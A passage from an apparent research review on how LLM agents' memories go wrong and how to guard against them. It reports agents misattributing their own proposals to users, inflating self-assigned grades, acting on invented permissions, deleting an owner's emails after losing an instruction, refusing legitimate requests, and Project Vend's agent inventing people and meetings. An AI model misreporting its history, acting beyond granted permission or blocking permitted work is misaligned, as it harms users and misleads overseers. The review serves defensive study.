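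Choi and colleagues also trained their agents with four additional goals, two of which improved the results. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, learning to predict rewards raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. The other goal raised it to 48.6 by penalising the agent when a change to the old summary caused a disproportionate change in its internal representation of the new one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether these agents carried fewer false claims forward. They also point out that a low rate of surviving errors means little without the share of true claims that survive, the same problem that arose with HaluMem's distractors.

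Some evidence suggests that training can help. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) trained models on annotated examples of correct updates, which showed them what to keep, change or discard. The trained models accumulated fewer errors over successive updates. The training targeted errors of every kind, so this result doesn't show that the models had favoured their own earlier claims.

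A false claim can also last because the agent acts on it. *Belief Memory* (2026) calls this self-reinforcing error. Suppose Maya's agent wrongly records that the server rejects large exports. It then splits every export into small ones, each of which succeeds, and every success seems to confirm the rule. This can happen even if the agent doesn't favour its own conclusions, because it never tries a large export and so never sees evidence against the rule. An examiner who finds an old false claim in a store should therefore check whether the agent ever had the chance to discover the truth.

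When agents retest their beliefs, they can correct them. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents' context was cleared every hour, so they could carry knowledge forward only through their memory files. One agent had recorded as a fact that a rock could not be placed. It later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and dropped the old belief. The agents had no assigned task and were told to be curious, so they had more reason to retry things than an agent with a deadline would. Even so, some false beliefs lasted. When the researchers deleted one from the memory files after the 30 hours, performance on a later task improved.

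An agent can also treat its own past proposals as settled decisions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with standing arrangements that an assistant proposes and the user ignores. For example, the assistant proposes declining all sales pitches, the user doesn't respond to the proposal, and a sales pitch arrives weeks later. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash with the memory system Mem0 carried out ignored proposals in 26% of cases. The figure rose to 53% when the agent also received the text of the assistant's proposals, with no indication of whether the user had accepted them. A better record of its proposals therefore made the agent more likely to act on them. But every proposal came from the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether a third party's ignored proposal would have had the same effect.

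### Swapped choices and pressure from the user

If models strongly favoured what they had said, they should object when someone misreports it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and asks them to explain it. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs of AI-written responses, pick the better one in each pair and give reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked what made it stronger.

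Nine of the 15 models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. People did far worse in a version of the test with 50 participants, noticing only 9% of 200 swaps, but the comparison is unfair to them. They saw only the swapped response when they explained their choice, while the models still had both responses and their own first answer in the context.

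In one of the rare failures, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a swapped choice during a pilot test. It had chosen response B because B tried to steer a discussion toward practical steps. When the experimenter told it that it had preferred A, it praised A for being direct and criticised B for going off on a tangent. These reasons supported the choice it was told it had made and contradicted its original ones.

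Wu then repeated the test with first answers that gave only a label, such as "A", without reasons. Four models accepted significantly more swaps. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate changed the most, rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every swap, and one accepted fewer than before. The label was still in the context, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked it every time.

Wu concludes that some models notice a swap mainly by comparing it with the reasons they wrote, while others go back to the two responses. Weaker preferences may also have contributed. Wu found that models accepted swaps more often when their preference was weak, and the models in the second test may have had weaker preferences because they did not write reasons.

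The version without reasons is more relevant to agents with long-term memory, because a memory writer with limited space is likely to keep a decision and drop the reasons for it. If the entry also records the wrong decision, the agent has even less information than DeepSeek-R1 had, since no correct label remains. It may then produce new reasons for a choice it didn't make. Storing a sentence of reasoning with each decision would give the agent something to check, though Wu's results suggest that only some models would benefit.

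In a third version of the test, the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time. Most of these models could identify what they had chosen but gave it up as soon as the user objected, a tendency to defer to the user known as sycophancy. This result is harder to reconcile with a strong pull toward consistency.

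Kumaran and colleagues found a similar weakness in their experiment with city latitudes. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its first answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount, which in this example would lower it to about 27%. Agreement changed its confidence by almost exactly the ideal amount. When Gemma could see its answer, it still overreacted to disagreement by a factor of about two, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden.

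An agent's errors may therefore favour its own earlier statements or the user's, depending on who spoke last. An agent working only from its notes may keep to what it said before, but the same agent may abandon a correct memory when Maya says she remembers it differently. A test of self-consistency bias should leave the user's opinion out of the questions, and a separate set should include a user's mistaken opinion.

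### A choice that never happened

An agent can also make up a past and then stay consistent with it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov later asked the models which option they had chosen.

The models hadn't chosen an option. The testing program wrote the "DONE" itself, and the text up to that point was identical in every run. A model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When the models were asked later, their answers were spread over the ten options. To check that the models could keep a secret choice when there was one, Shkolnikov wrote a choice into the context in other runs ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), and the models then put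 about 99.9% of their probability on that option.

Shkolnikov next let a model name an option, added that answer to the conversation and asked again. The model favoured the same option in about 99% of cases, although its first answer had been close to a random draw. When asked why it had chosen that option, it gave reasons that fitted the choice.

Once the conversation contains the statement "I chose 7", it is sensible for the model to repeat it, and copying from the context is enough to explain why it does. The error is in the first answer, when the model should have said it had no record of a choice. But if an agent saves that first answer to its memory store, every later session will treat it as a fact. For example, Maya might ask in June why the agent proposed in May to delete the backups instead of moving them to another disk. If nobody recorded a reason at the time, the agent may invent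 one, save it, and repeat it in July and August.

Agreement between those later accounts would be worthless as evidence, because they all come from one invention. An examiner can avoid this by restoring ten copies of the agent from a save made before anyone asked, putting the question to each, and comparing the answers. In Shkolnikov's games, a model without a recorded choice gave answers such as 3, 7, 1 and 8 when asked repeatedly, while a model with one always gave the same answer. Widely varying answers strongly suggest that the agent has no memory of the matter. Matching answers are weaker evidence that it does, because the agent may invent the same obvious reason every time.

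Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real case in which an agent explained one invention with another. The company had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop for about a month. On 31 March 2025 the agent reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, but nobody by that name worked there. After an employee pointed this out, the agent claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with that team, which never took place, at which it learned that someone had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving this explanation, the agent went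 back to normal. Like the adopted children of Moscovitch's patient HW, the meeting was a second falsehood that reconciled the first with the facts, but it gave the agent a reason to drop its claim to be human rather than defend it. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, and a single case can't show whether agents usually invent explanations that defend what they said before or ones that let them take it back.

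## Do errors favour success, certainty and permission?

When Claude Code wrote "Please deploy" and later attributed the message to its user, it lost credit for the decision but appeared to gain permission to carry it out. Models in the word-pair test also tended to attribute their own words to someone else, though no permission was at stake. Whether such errors favour the agent depends on what the examiner means by "favour", so the examiner has to define it before counting them.

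Whether an error favours the agent also depends on how things turned out. Suppose the agent proposes deleting the backups, deletes them, and later remembers the proposal as Maya's. The agent loses some credit if the deletion repaired the export, but escapes the blame if it destroyed files that Omar needed. Either way, the agent's record now contains a request that Maya never made.

The paired-log test already marks success, certainty and permission separately, so an error that adds permission can't cancel one that takes away credit. Here, an error also favours success if it moves the cause of a failure away from the agent, and it favours permission if the record allows the agent to do something that the real history doesn't.

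The examiner can then vary whether the agent's proposals turned out well and whether they needed Maya's approval. If the agent credits its proposals to her equally often in all four combinations, it is losing track of who proposed what. More of these errors after bad outcomes would suggest a bias toward shifting blame, and more of them when the agent needed approval would suggest a bias toward remembering permission. The examiner also has to count how often the agent credits Maya's proposals to itself, because it might just remember everything that went badly less accurately.

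### Agents that grade their own work

The Reflexion agent in *Honest Lying* wrote false notes about its task, but the simulation at least told it that it had failed. Many agents get no such report. Some grade their own attempts and store the grade, so a wrong grade becomes a false memory of success or failure. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied what happens when an agent learns from memories of this kind. Its routine has four steps:

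1. Retrieve similar past attempts, along with their grades.
2. Answer the new question with those attempts in view.
3. Grade the answer without knowing the correct one.
4. Store the question, the answer and the grade.

The main test used 1,534 questions that an agent had to answer by writing a database query. The agent judged 76% of its wrong answers to be correct and 10% of its right answers to be wrong. About 46% of the answers were wrong, so out of every 100 attempts, roughly 35 failures entered the memory store as successes and 5 successes entered as failures. Each error rate is a share of its own group, so the different numbers of right and wrong answers don't explain the bias towards success.

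In a separate test on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Figures like these can't show a bias towards success by themselves, because a grader that passes 41% of wrong answers might fail just as many right ones.

A false grade does more damage the more the agent uses the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues treat a memory's influence as the product of how often the search returns it and how far the agent trusts it. Some systems prefer memories with high grades. If *b* is the amount by which a grade is too high, and a smaller *T* means a stronger preference for high grades, the false grade can multiply the influence of wrong memories by up to

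e^(*b*/*T*)

For a failure graded 1 instead of 0, with *T* = 0.5, the limit is about 7.4. The database agent searched by similarity alone, so a false grade did not make the search return a memory more often. But the agent saw the grade and could copy a bad query because the query was marked a success in its own records.

The agent gave a wrong answer to 32% of questions when none of the retrieved attempts was a failure graded as a success, and to 61% when all of them were. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, because the search returns attempts at similar questions and a confusing database can cause errors both times. The gap remained within each difficulty level (simple, moderate and challenging), which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

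Asadolahi and colleagues also calculated how far the store should decay. Let *p* be the share of recorded successes that were really failures. From the measurements above, they estimated the agent's error rate as *e* = 0.32 + 0.38*p*, and the next value of *p* is then

0.76*e* / [0.76*e* + 0.90(1 − *e*)]

If false memories had no effect on later answers, *e* would stay at 0.32 and *p* would be 28%. With that effect included, *p* settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%. This match is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks, because the 42% follows directly from the two grading rates and the 46% of answers that were wrong, regardless of why they were wrong.

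Even this memory helped a little. The agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly with it and 52.4% without any memory.

Having another model regrade the answers helped little. For 300 factual answers by Claude Haiku, the correlation between the stored grade and the truth was 0.22. Corrections based on GPT-5.4's grades raised it to 0.32, and corrections based on a panel of three GPT-5.4 models raised it to 0.27. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. The GPT models judged many of the same wrong answers to be correct as the original grader had. A good corrector therefore has to be right often and make different mistakes from the original grader.

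For the database agent, the researchers wrote a program called LUCID that looks for signs of failure without knowing the correct answer. It changes a grade from success to failure if the query crashes, returns nothing, or searches for a name that isn't in the question, which suggests the agent copied it from another attempt. About 90% of the attempts it flagged were wrong. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two orderings of the questions. But LUCID only lowers grades, so it can't correct the grade when the agent recorded a good answer as a failure.

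These results show a clear lean toward success, but not necessarily toward the agent's own success. When GPT models err in the same direction as Claude on Claude's answers, it is most likely because the wrong answers look right to all of them. Testing whether ownership adds to this lean would require attributing the same attempts once to the agent itself and once to another agent, as in the paired-log test. *Self-Attribution Bias* gives some reason to expect that ownership does add to it.

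### Bad luck leaves a deeper mark than good luck

Agents also draw lessons from outcomes that were partly luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found nearly the reverse of a self-flattering pattern, in which agents would blame unlucky failures on chance and treat lucky successes as proof of good judgement.

Each of the 256 test cases had two interchangeable tools and a log of at least 180 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted previous run used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model was then given the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki tested eleven models, after developing the test in a pilot and then finalising and publishing the analysis plan before the main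 experiment.

| Previous run | Chose the worse tool, with the lesson from that run (%) | Chose the worse tool, with an irrelevant note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For the better tool, the lesson increased the last outcome's effect on the choice by (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. For the worse tool's lucky success, the increase was 0.2 points. A lesson from a chance failure thus led some models to avoid a good tool, while a lesson from a lucky success hardly ever led them to choose a bad one.

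Models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one of its lessons, Opus described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", which is what a good memory writer should record.

Two features of the experiment may have created the difference between good and bad luck. After a lucky success, the log still contained strong evidence against the worse tool, so even a bad lesson had little chance to change the choice. After a failure, the model's instruction for writing a lesson was to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implied that something needed changing. With one neutral instruction for both outcomes and an explicit option to change nothing, the 11.6% fell to 3.1%. Telling the model to judge the decision by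 what the agent knew beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%.

Not all of the 11.6% is error, either. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the logs with a note that failures were independent. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have suspected that a fault was still present. The lessons also needn't contain anything false about the past. The study is good evidence that a memory system can lean toward failure, but the scripts described what "an agent" had done. The model wasn't remembering its own work, so the study is weak evidence about how an agent does that.

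### Who gets the blame

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for the same pattern.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no definite cause. In half, the fault could lie with either an agent or its user's instructions; in the other half, with either the agent that carried out a plan or the one that made it. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor, and had to say whether the cause was internal or external to the agent.

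The researchers counted changes in both directions. In the cases with a user, models blamed outside causes as the agent but blamed the agent as the auditor 104 times, and did the opposite 12 times. In the cases with two agents, the counts were 154 and 33. If the models had merely been inconsistent, the changes would have split about evenly, but the first, defensive kind was more common for all six models in both sets.

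But even in the role of the agent that had failed, every model blamed the agent in most of the cases with a user, from 55% for Qwen3-4B to 95% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 cases out of 100. The models were defensive in that they blamed the agent less often than they did as auditors, but they still blamed it more often than an even split between agent and user would. Neither comparison measures error, because the accounts had no true cause.

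Li and colleagues also used failures with a known cause. A model had to answer questions from retrieved material. If the necessary material was missing, the cause lay outside the model, and if it was there, the cause was the model's reasoning. Three models diagnosed these failures on two sets of tasks, with prompts that cast them as either a defensive executor or a critical observer. In four of the six comparisons, most of the changes between roles were defensive, and in the other two fewer than half were. Some of this defensiveness came from the models following their prompts.

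Errors caused by an agent's position in a process can also look like self-protection. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents from different companies tried to trace faults along a chain. With three companies, agents running on GPT correctly traced 13.4% of the faults that began in their own company and 44.3% of those that began elsewhere. For Claude, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%.

The gap disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the fault. An agent at the point where the fault entered received it with its incoming material, so it blamed whoever had sent that material. Accuracy varied from 5.4% to 97.7% by position, even when every agent in the chain came from the same company. A test of memory also needs to control for position, because an agent's own mistakes may appear at a different point in the log from other people's.

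*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared agents with people more directly. Pairs took risks together, and each member said how much credit they deserved after a gain and how much blame after a loss. The more cautious people claimed 0.469 of the credit but accepted 0.300 of the blame. For the more cautious agents, the figures were 0.434 and 0.430. The riskier agents accepted somewhat less blame than credit. Overall, the gap between credit and blame was smaller for agents than for people, but agents gave the middle answer in 74% of trials, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

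### How a "probably" disappears

Memory writers can also record a guess as a fact by dropping a single word of doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how often memory systems do this and what agents do with the resulting memories.

Kwon gave two commercial memory systems, mem0 and LangMem, casual remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted". For all five phrasings, both systems recorded as fact that Alice had administrator rights. A store that kept each message word for word preserved the tentative phrasing every time. Kwon also tried three other models for writing mem0's entries, and each of the four models, including the original, dropped the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings.

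An access-control agent then decided whether to grant requests from Alice, who actually had only viewer rights. The table shows the share of requests it wrongly granted, depending on what its memory contained.

| Memory entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Qwen 2.5 72B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is an administrator | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
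| The same, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, falsely credited to the official system | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an administrator | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumour has it that she is | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The recurring 81% reflects the mix of requests. When the entry was a flat statement, the models granted every request that an administrator could make. Naming the source made little difference. Some words of doubt made a large difference, but "reportedly" worked no better than a flat statement on four of the five models.

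Losing the doubt in a memory can also make agents too restrictive. Kwon reversed the test, so that Alice was an administrator but the memory recorded her as a viewer. When the entry stated this as fact, all three models tested refused every legitimate request. When it described her as "probably only a viewer", Claude Sonnet and Llama passed the decision to a person, while GPT-4o-mini still refused.

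When a memory entry leaves out the doubt in a claim, the agent treats the claim as settled, whether it permits or forbids an action. If Maya says that Omar will probably object to the deletion and the entry reads "Omar objects to the deletion", the error adds certainty but makes the agent less likely to believe it has permission. A study that tested only tentative permissions recorded as firm ones would have made this loss of doubt look like a bias toward permission.

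It is less clear whether memory errors add certainty more often than they remove it. For ordinary consolidation, Kwon counted how often a hedge disappeared but not how often a plain statement gained one. The second error is probably rarer, since shortening a text seldom adds words like "probably", but an examiner should count both. The remarks also came from users, so these counts don't show whether agents inflate their *own* certainty. To test that, the examiner could have the agent make a hedged guess in some histories and Maya make the same guess in others, then compare how often each hedge survives.

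This can happen without anyone planting a falsehood. In some of Kwon's test sessions, Alice's promotion was real, but she lost her rights in a later session that the memory system never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When she lost her rights in the same session as the promotion, it wrongly granted none. There were only four sessions of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

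When the memory writer was told to preserve the speaker's doubt, wrong grants after hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%. Confident statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them.

### False permissions and lost permissions

An agent that forgets a restriction can also act as if it had permission. In February 2026, an email agent was supposed to check with its owner before acting. It lost that instruction when it compressed its notes, and deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this case and introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often an agent's own memory creates permission by mistake.

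In one of its histories, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then restricts the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That listing doesn't authorise any purchases, but the memory writer adds refreshments to the permission. When someone requests $6,000 of refreshments, a second model, which sees only the memory, places the order.

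A program that the models can't see keeps the correct list of permissions. The main measure is

false-authority rate = (forbidden requests that the memory allows) / (all forbidden requests)

Multiplying this by the share of such requests that the second model carries out gives the rate of forbidden actions caused by false memories. Each forbidden request is also paired with an allowed one that differs in one detail, such as the amount, so the benchmark can count lost permissions too. Because there are as many allowed requests as forbidden ones, both errors have equally many chances to occur.

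Seven models wrote memories for histories about purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When they updated a structured list of permissions after each part of a history, the false-authority rate (how often the memory wrongly allowed a request) reached 45.4% in finance. A second model then acted on the memories. It carried out the forbidden request in 386 of the 390 trials (99.0%) in which the memory wrongly allowed it, but in only one of 390 when the memory was corrected and everything else stayed the same. The memory therefore caused the failures, and even a more careful model would have had little information in the same entry to show that it was wrong.

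The table compares this ordinary memory with event-based memory, one of the safeguards that Cerruti and colleagues tested. In event-based memory, the writer records only what changed in each part of the history, and a program works out the current permissions from those records.

| Field | Ordinary memory: false permissions (%) | Ordinary memory: lost permissions (%) | Event-based memory: false permissions (%) | Event-based memory: lost permissions (%) |
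|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 25.9 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 10.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 10.5 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Finance | 45.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 76.2 |
| All requests | 23.2 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 32.3 |

With ordinary memory, false permissions outnumbered lost ones by more than three to one. With event-based memory, the same models lost more permissions than they invented, also by more than three to one. A fixed preference for permission would not reverse like this. The models often failed to record changes, and in the event-based design an unrecorded grant is lost.

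The histories also help to explain why errors in ordinary memory lean towards permission. In purchasing and finance, nearly all the false permissions arose when a colleague or a computer system repeated an outdated permission and the writer took it for a new one. In a set of otherwise identical purchasing histories, the false-authority rate was 0.5% without such repetitions and 17.5% with two. In the caterer example, the outdated permission was the broader one. If the manager had raised the limit from $6,000 to $9,000 and colleagues had kept quoting the old figure, the same mistake would have left the agent with less permission than it really had. EAL-Bench would need a matching set of histories in which the outdated permission is the narrower one to separate any bias in the models from the effect of the histories.

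In cybersecurity, which lacked that material, most false permissions arose because the memory system rejected an update that replaced the whole list, often because the new list was too long or badly formatted. The agent then kept permissions it should have lost and missed ones it should have gained. That would explain why the two rates are almost equal.

Event-based memory carries a heavy cost in refused work. So does source filtering, another of the four safeguards, which deletes a permission unless every message it cites came from someone entitled to grant it. The next table gives the share of requests that the agent carried out. (The two baselines differ slightly because the researchers ran each comparison afresh.)

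| Safeguard | Forbidden requests carried out, before → after (%) | Allowed requests carried out, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source filtering | 23.5 → 7.3 | 93.1 → 53.2 |
| Event-based memory | 23.4 → 9.3 | 93.0 → 68.6 |

When allowed and forbidden requests were equally common, source filtering blocked about 2.5 legitimate actions for every forbidden one it prevented, and event-based memory blocked about 1.7. In purchasing, source filtering cut the share of allowed requests carried out from 96.2% to 12.8%, because valid permissions often cited a colleague's message as well as the manager's. It changed nothing in cybersecurity, where the false permissions came from people entitled to give them but were out of date. Whether these methods are worth using depends on the job, because a forbidden trade may do far more harm than a failure to order lunch.

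The other two safeguards can reduce forbidden actions without blocking more allowed ones. When the writer rebuilt its memory from the full history after every third part, the share of forbidden requests carried out fell from 23.5% to 4.9%, while the share of allowed requests carried out rose from 93.1% to 95.2%. However, the writer had to read up to three times as much text, and a rebuild helps only if it comes after the misleading messages. The fourth safeguard is an instruction to record only what an authorised person has granted. It greatly reduced forbidden actions in purchasing and finance without blocking more allowed ones, but in cybersecurity it raised the rate of forbidden actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the memory system rejected even more of the writers' updates.

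Checking only whether a memory is true would miss some of these errors. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) points out that a true claim can gain authority that its source never had. Suppose Maya correctly said that Omar usually deletes old backups. If a memory entry turns this into a standing rule for the agent, it gives the agent permission to delete old backups, even though the statement about Omar is still true.

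Cerruti and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent's own actions enter its history. After each request, they added a line to the log stating what the agent had done, and the memory writer updated the permissions. A control version used neutral notices instead. In one purchasing case, the agent correctly referred a $5,700 coffee order to a manager instead of placing it. The memory writer treated the log line about that referral as approval and created a permission for exactly that order.

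Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permissions that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. The agents nevertheless carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer allowed requests than in the control, and only 2.7 points more forbidden ones, although the invented permissions look strongly self-favouring when counted alone. In cybersecurity, where this drop in allowed requests was largest, the final memories also held fewer genuine permissions, 4.4 per history compared with 5.8. The researchers haven't traced which log lines caused the drop. The instruction to record only authorised grants removed 91% of the invented permissions but did not restore the lost work.

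## Reducing false memories by keeping the source attached

If the May entry in Maya's store says that she approved the fix and cites her message of 14 April, anyone who checks the citation can see the mistake. Without the citation, someone has to search weeks of transcripts. An operator can protect the link between a memory and its source at five points, but no single remedy deals with all three kinds of false memory.

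| Remedy | Invented events | Merged episodes | Misattributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the raw transcript | Helps to detect them later | Helps to detect them later | Helps to detect them later |
| Record the source when writing | Makes them harder to write, since each entry needs a citation | Exposes them through mismatched dates | Prevents them if a program copies the speaker's label |
| Check each entry before storing it | Catches many | Misses many | Catches them only if the checker sees who spoke |
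| Show the source when answering | Does not prevent them | Helps if each detail has its own date | Prevents wrong guesses if the label is right |
| Decline to answer without support | Prevents new ones, but not those already in the store | Does not prevent them | Does not prevent them |

### Keep the transcript

Keeping a transcript doesn't prevent false memories unless the agent rereads it, but every later check depends on having one. An agent may also answer better from the transcript than from its notes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, compared the two on HaluMem. A model that searched the raw dialogue answered 74.13% of the questions correctly, while one that searched notes written in a single pass answered 50.66%. The notes were about a twelfth as long, which is the main reason to use them. Repeated rewriting damages notes, so a system that needs shorter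 ones should write new ones from the transcript.

*Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that never alters its stored evidence and checks new facts against it. An agent can use that evidence to check whether Maya made a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

An agent still has to find the right lines in a long transcript. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested several search methods on 2,000 questions about 1,207 logs of agents working on computers. They counted how often a search found all the evidence for an answer within 2,048 tokens. It did so for 53.7% of the questions when the log was cut into blocks of up to 512 tokens, and for 72.8% when the log was cut along the inputs and outputs of each tool. Adding links between related steps, such as one tool's output supplying a file name to another, raised this to 77.3%.

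The links helped only when an answer needed facts from several events, where they added 11.8 percentage points. When the answer lay in a single event, they added 0.2 points, which is well within chance. When there was room for only 256 tokens, the links slightly reduced the amount of evidence found. An agent that needs to know when Maya's export stopped has to find one line of the log, so the links don't help it.

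Better search had a less certain effect on the answers. On the harder questions, accuracy rose from 71.7% with fixed blocks to 77.8% with the links, but the confidence interval for the gain starts at zero. Even when given all the evidence, the model answered only 86.3% correctly.

The experiment provides little evidence about confusion over who said what. The tool-based blocks left out ordinary messages, and the answer to every question was in a tool's input or output, so part of the gain may come from removing text that could not contain the answer. Each question also concerned a single log, so the study did not test memory across sessions.

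### Record the source when writing

Jin and colleagues make the source part of the memory format in their system, MEMIR. It keeps three kinds of item apart:

- spans, which are verbatim passages from the conversation;
- cues, such as names, times and events, which help the search but do not count as facts;
- claims, which a model writes and which are the only items that count as facts.

If *S* is the set of all stored spans and sup(*a*) is the set that claim *a* cites, every claim must satisfy

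∅ ≠ sup(*a*) ⊆ *S*

A claim must cite at least one passage, and it can cite only original passages, not earlier claims. An invented claim in the notes therefore can't serve as evidence for another.

Suppose the memory writer credits Maya with the agent's guess about the old backups.

1. MEMIR stores the agent's sentence as a span, with "old backups" as a cue.
2. The writer produces the claim "Maya found that old backups had filled the disk" and cites the span.
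3. The claim passes, because the span exists. Jin and colleagues describe no check that a span supports the claim citing it.
4. On 2 June Maya asks what filled the disk. Whether the search finds the span, the cue or the claim, it leads to the claim.
5. The answering model receives the claim together with the span. If the span shows who was speaking, the model can see that the agent was guessing. If the model relies on the claim, it repeats the error.

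MEMIR therefore doesn't prevent this misattribution, but it gives the answering model a chance to correct it. That chance matters more because the model that writes the claims is instructed to state the underlying fact and avoid sentences whose main point is that someone said or asked something. It may write "Old backups filled the disk on server B", in which case only the span shows who said so. MEMIR also discards any span that has no claim attached, so if the model writes no claim for Maya's message about asking Omar, the answering model will never see that message, even if the search finds it.

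The format protects better against invented events and merged episodes. To record a deletion that never happened, the writer would have to cite a passage that doesn't describe one, and a later check could catch that. The writer also works on one page of conversation at a time, so it has little chance to merge events from April with events from May. The answering model can still merge them, because it may receive claims from both months.

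On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, MEMIR scored highest on three of the four question types among the 11 systems with judge's scores. It scored 89.5 on questions about a single session, against 87.4 for the next best system, and 70.2 on questions that combine several sessions, where the leader scored 74.8. Jin and colleagues used only the 1,540 answerable questions, which leaves out the trap questions that swap one speaker for the other, so the results show that MEMIR finds facts well but not that it keeps speakers apart.

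Recording a source also doesn't identify which event an entry is about. Many systems give each changeable fact a key, such as "Alex's meeting time", and replace the old value when a new one arrives under the same key. In Deng and Sinchaisri's *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the keys were correct, compared with 70.3% without keys.

Wrong keys cause a different problem, because an update can overwrite a separate fact. When Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately filed 20% of updates under another fact's key, 22.5% of queries lost the current value. Four language models that assigned keys recognised more updates than a simple rule did, but produced fewer clean results because they sometimes merged separate facts. In Maya's store, the key "export result" would let the record of May's failed export overwrite that of April's successful one,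 while "export result, 12 May" would keep both.

### Check an entry before storing it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a filter between the memory writer and the store. The name suggests that it tests whether new memories agree with old ones, but its definition describes something else. A model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the source text supports a new entry. It does this *K* times, and the filter takes the average:

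*p* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K*

The filter stores the entry if *p* reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. In their tests on short artificial texts, however, ten ratings instead of one improved precision by at most one or two percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from asking about support once.

In the tests on real conversations, however, the filter took its supporting text from the memory store and did favour entries that agreed with existing memories. Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into the store, so entries that agreed with it were usually right. They did not test what happens when the store is wrong.

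If Maya's store already contained a false approval, a filter that checked her later correction, "I never approved that", against the store might reject it for contradicting the approval. The filter would accept the correction if it checked her actual message instead. An optional setting that raises the threshold as the store fills, from 0.4 to 0.8 in some of the tests, could make this worse. A false entry rated 0.5 could get in early, while a true correction with the same rating would be rejected a year later. To test for this, testers could plant false facts in half of the stores, offer the truth later, and count how often the filter rejects it.

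Zhang and Li tested the filter on pairs of entries, one correct and one with a single wrong detail. The published percentages fit the following counts.

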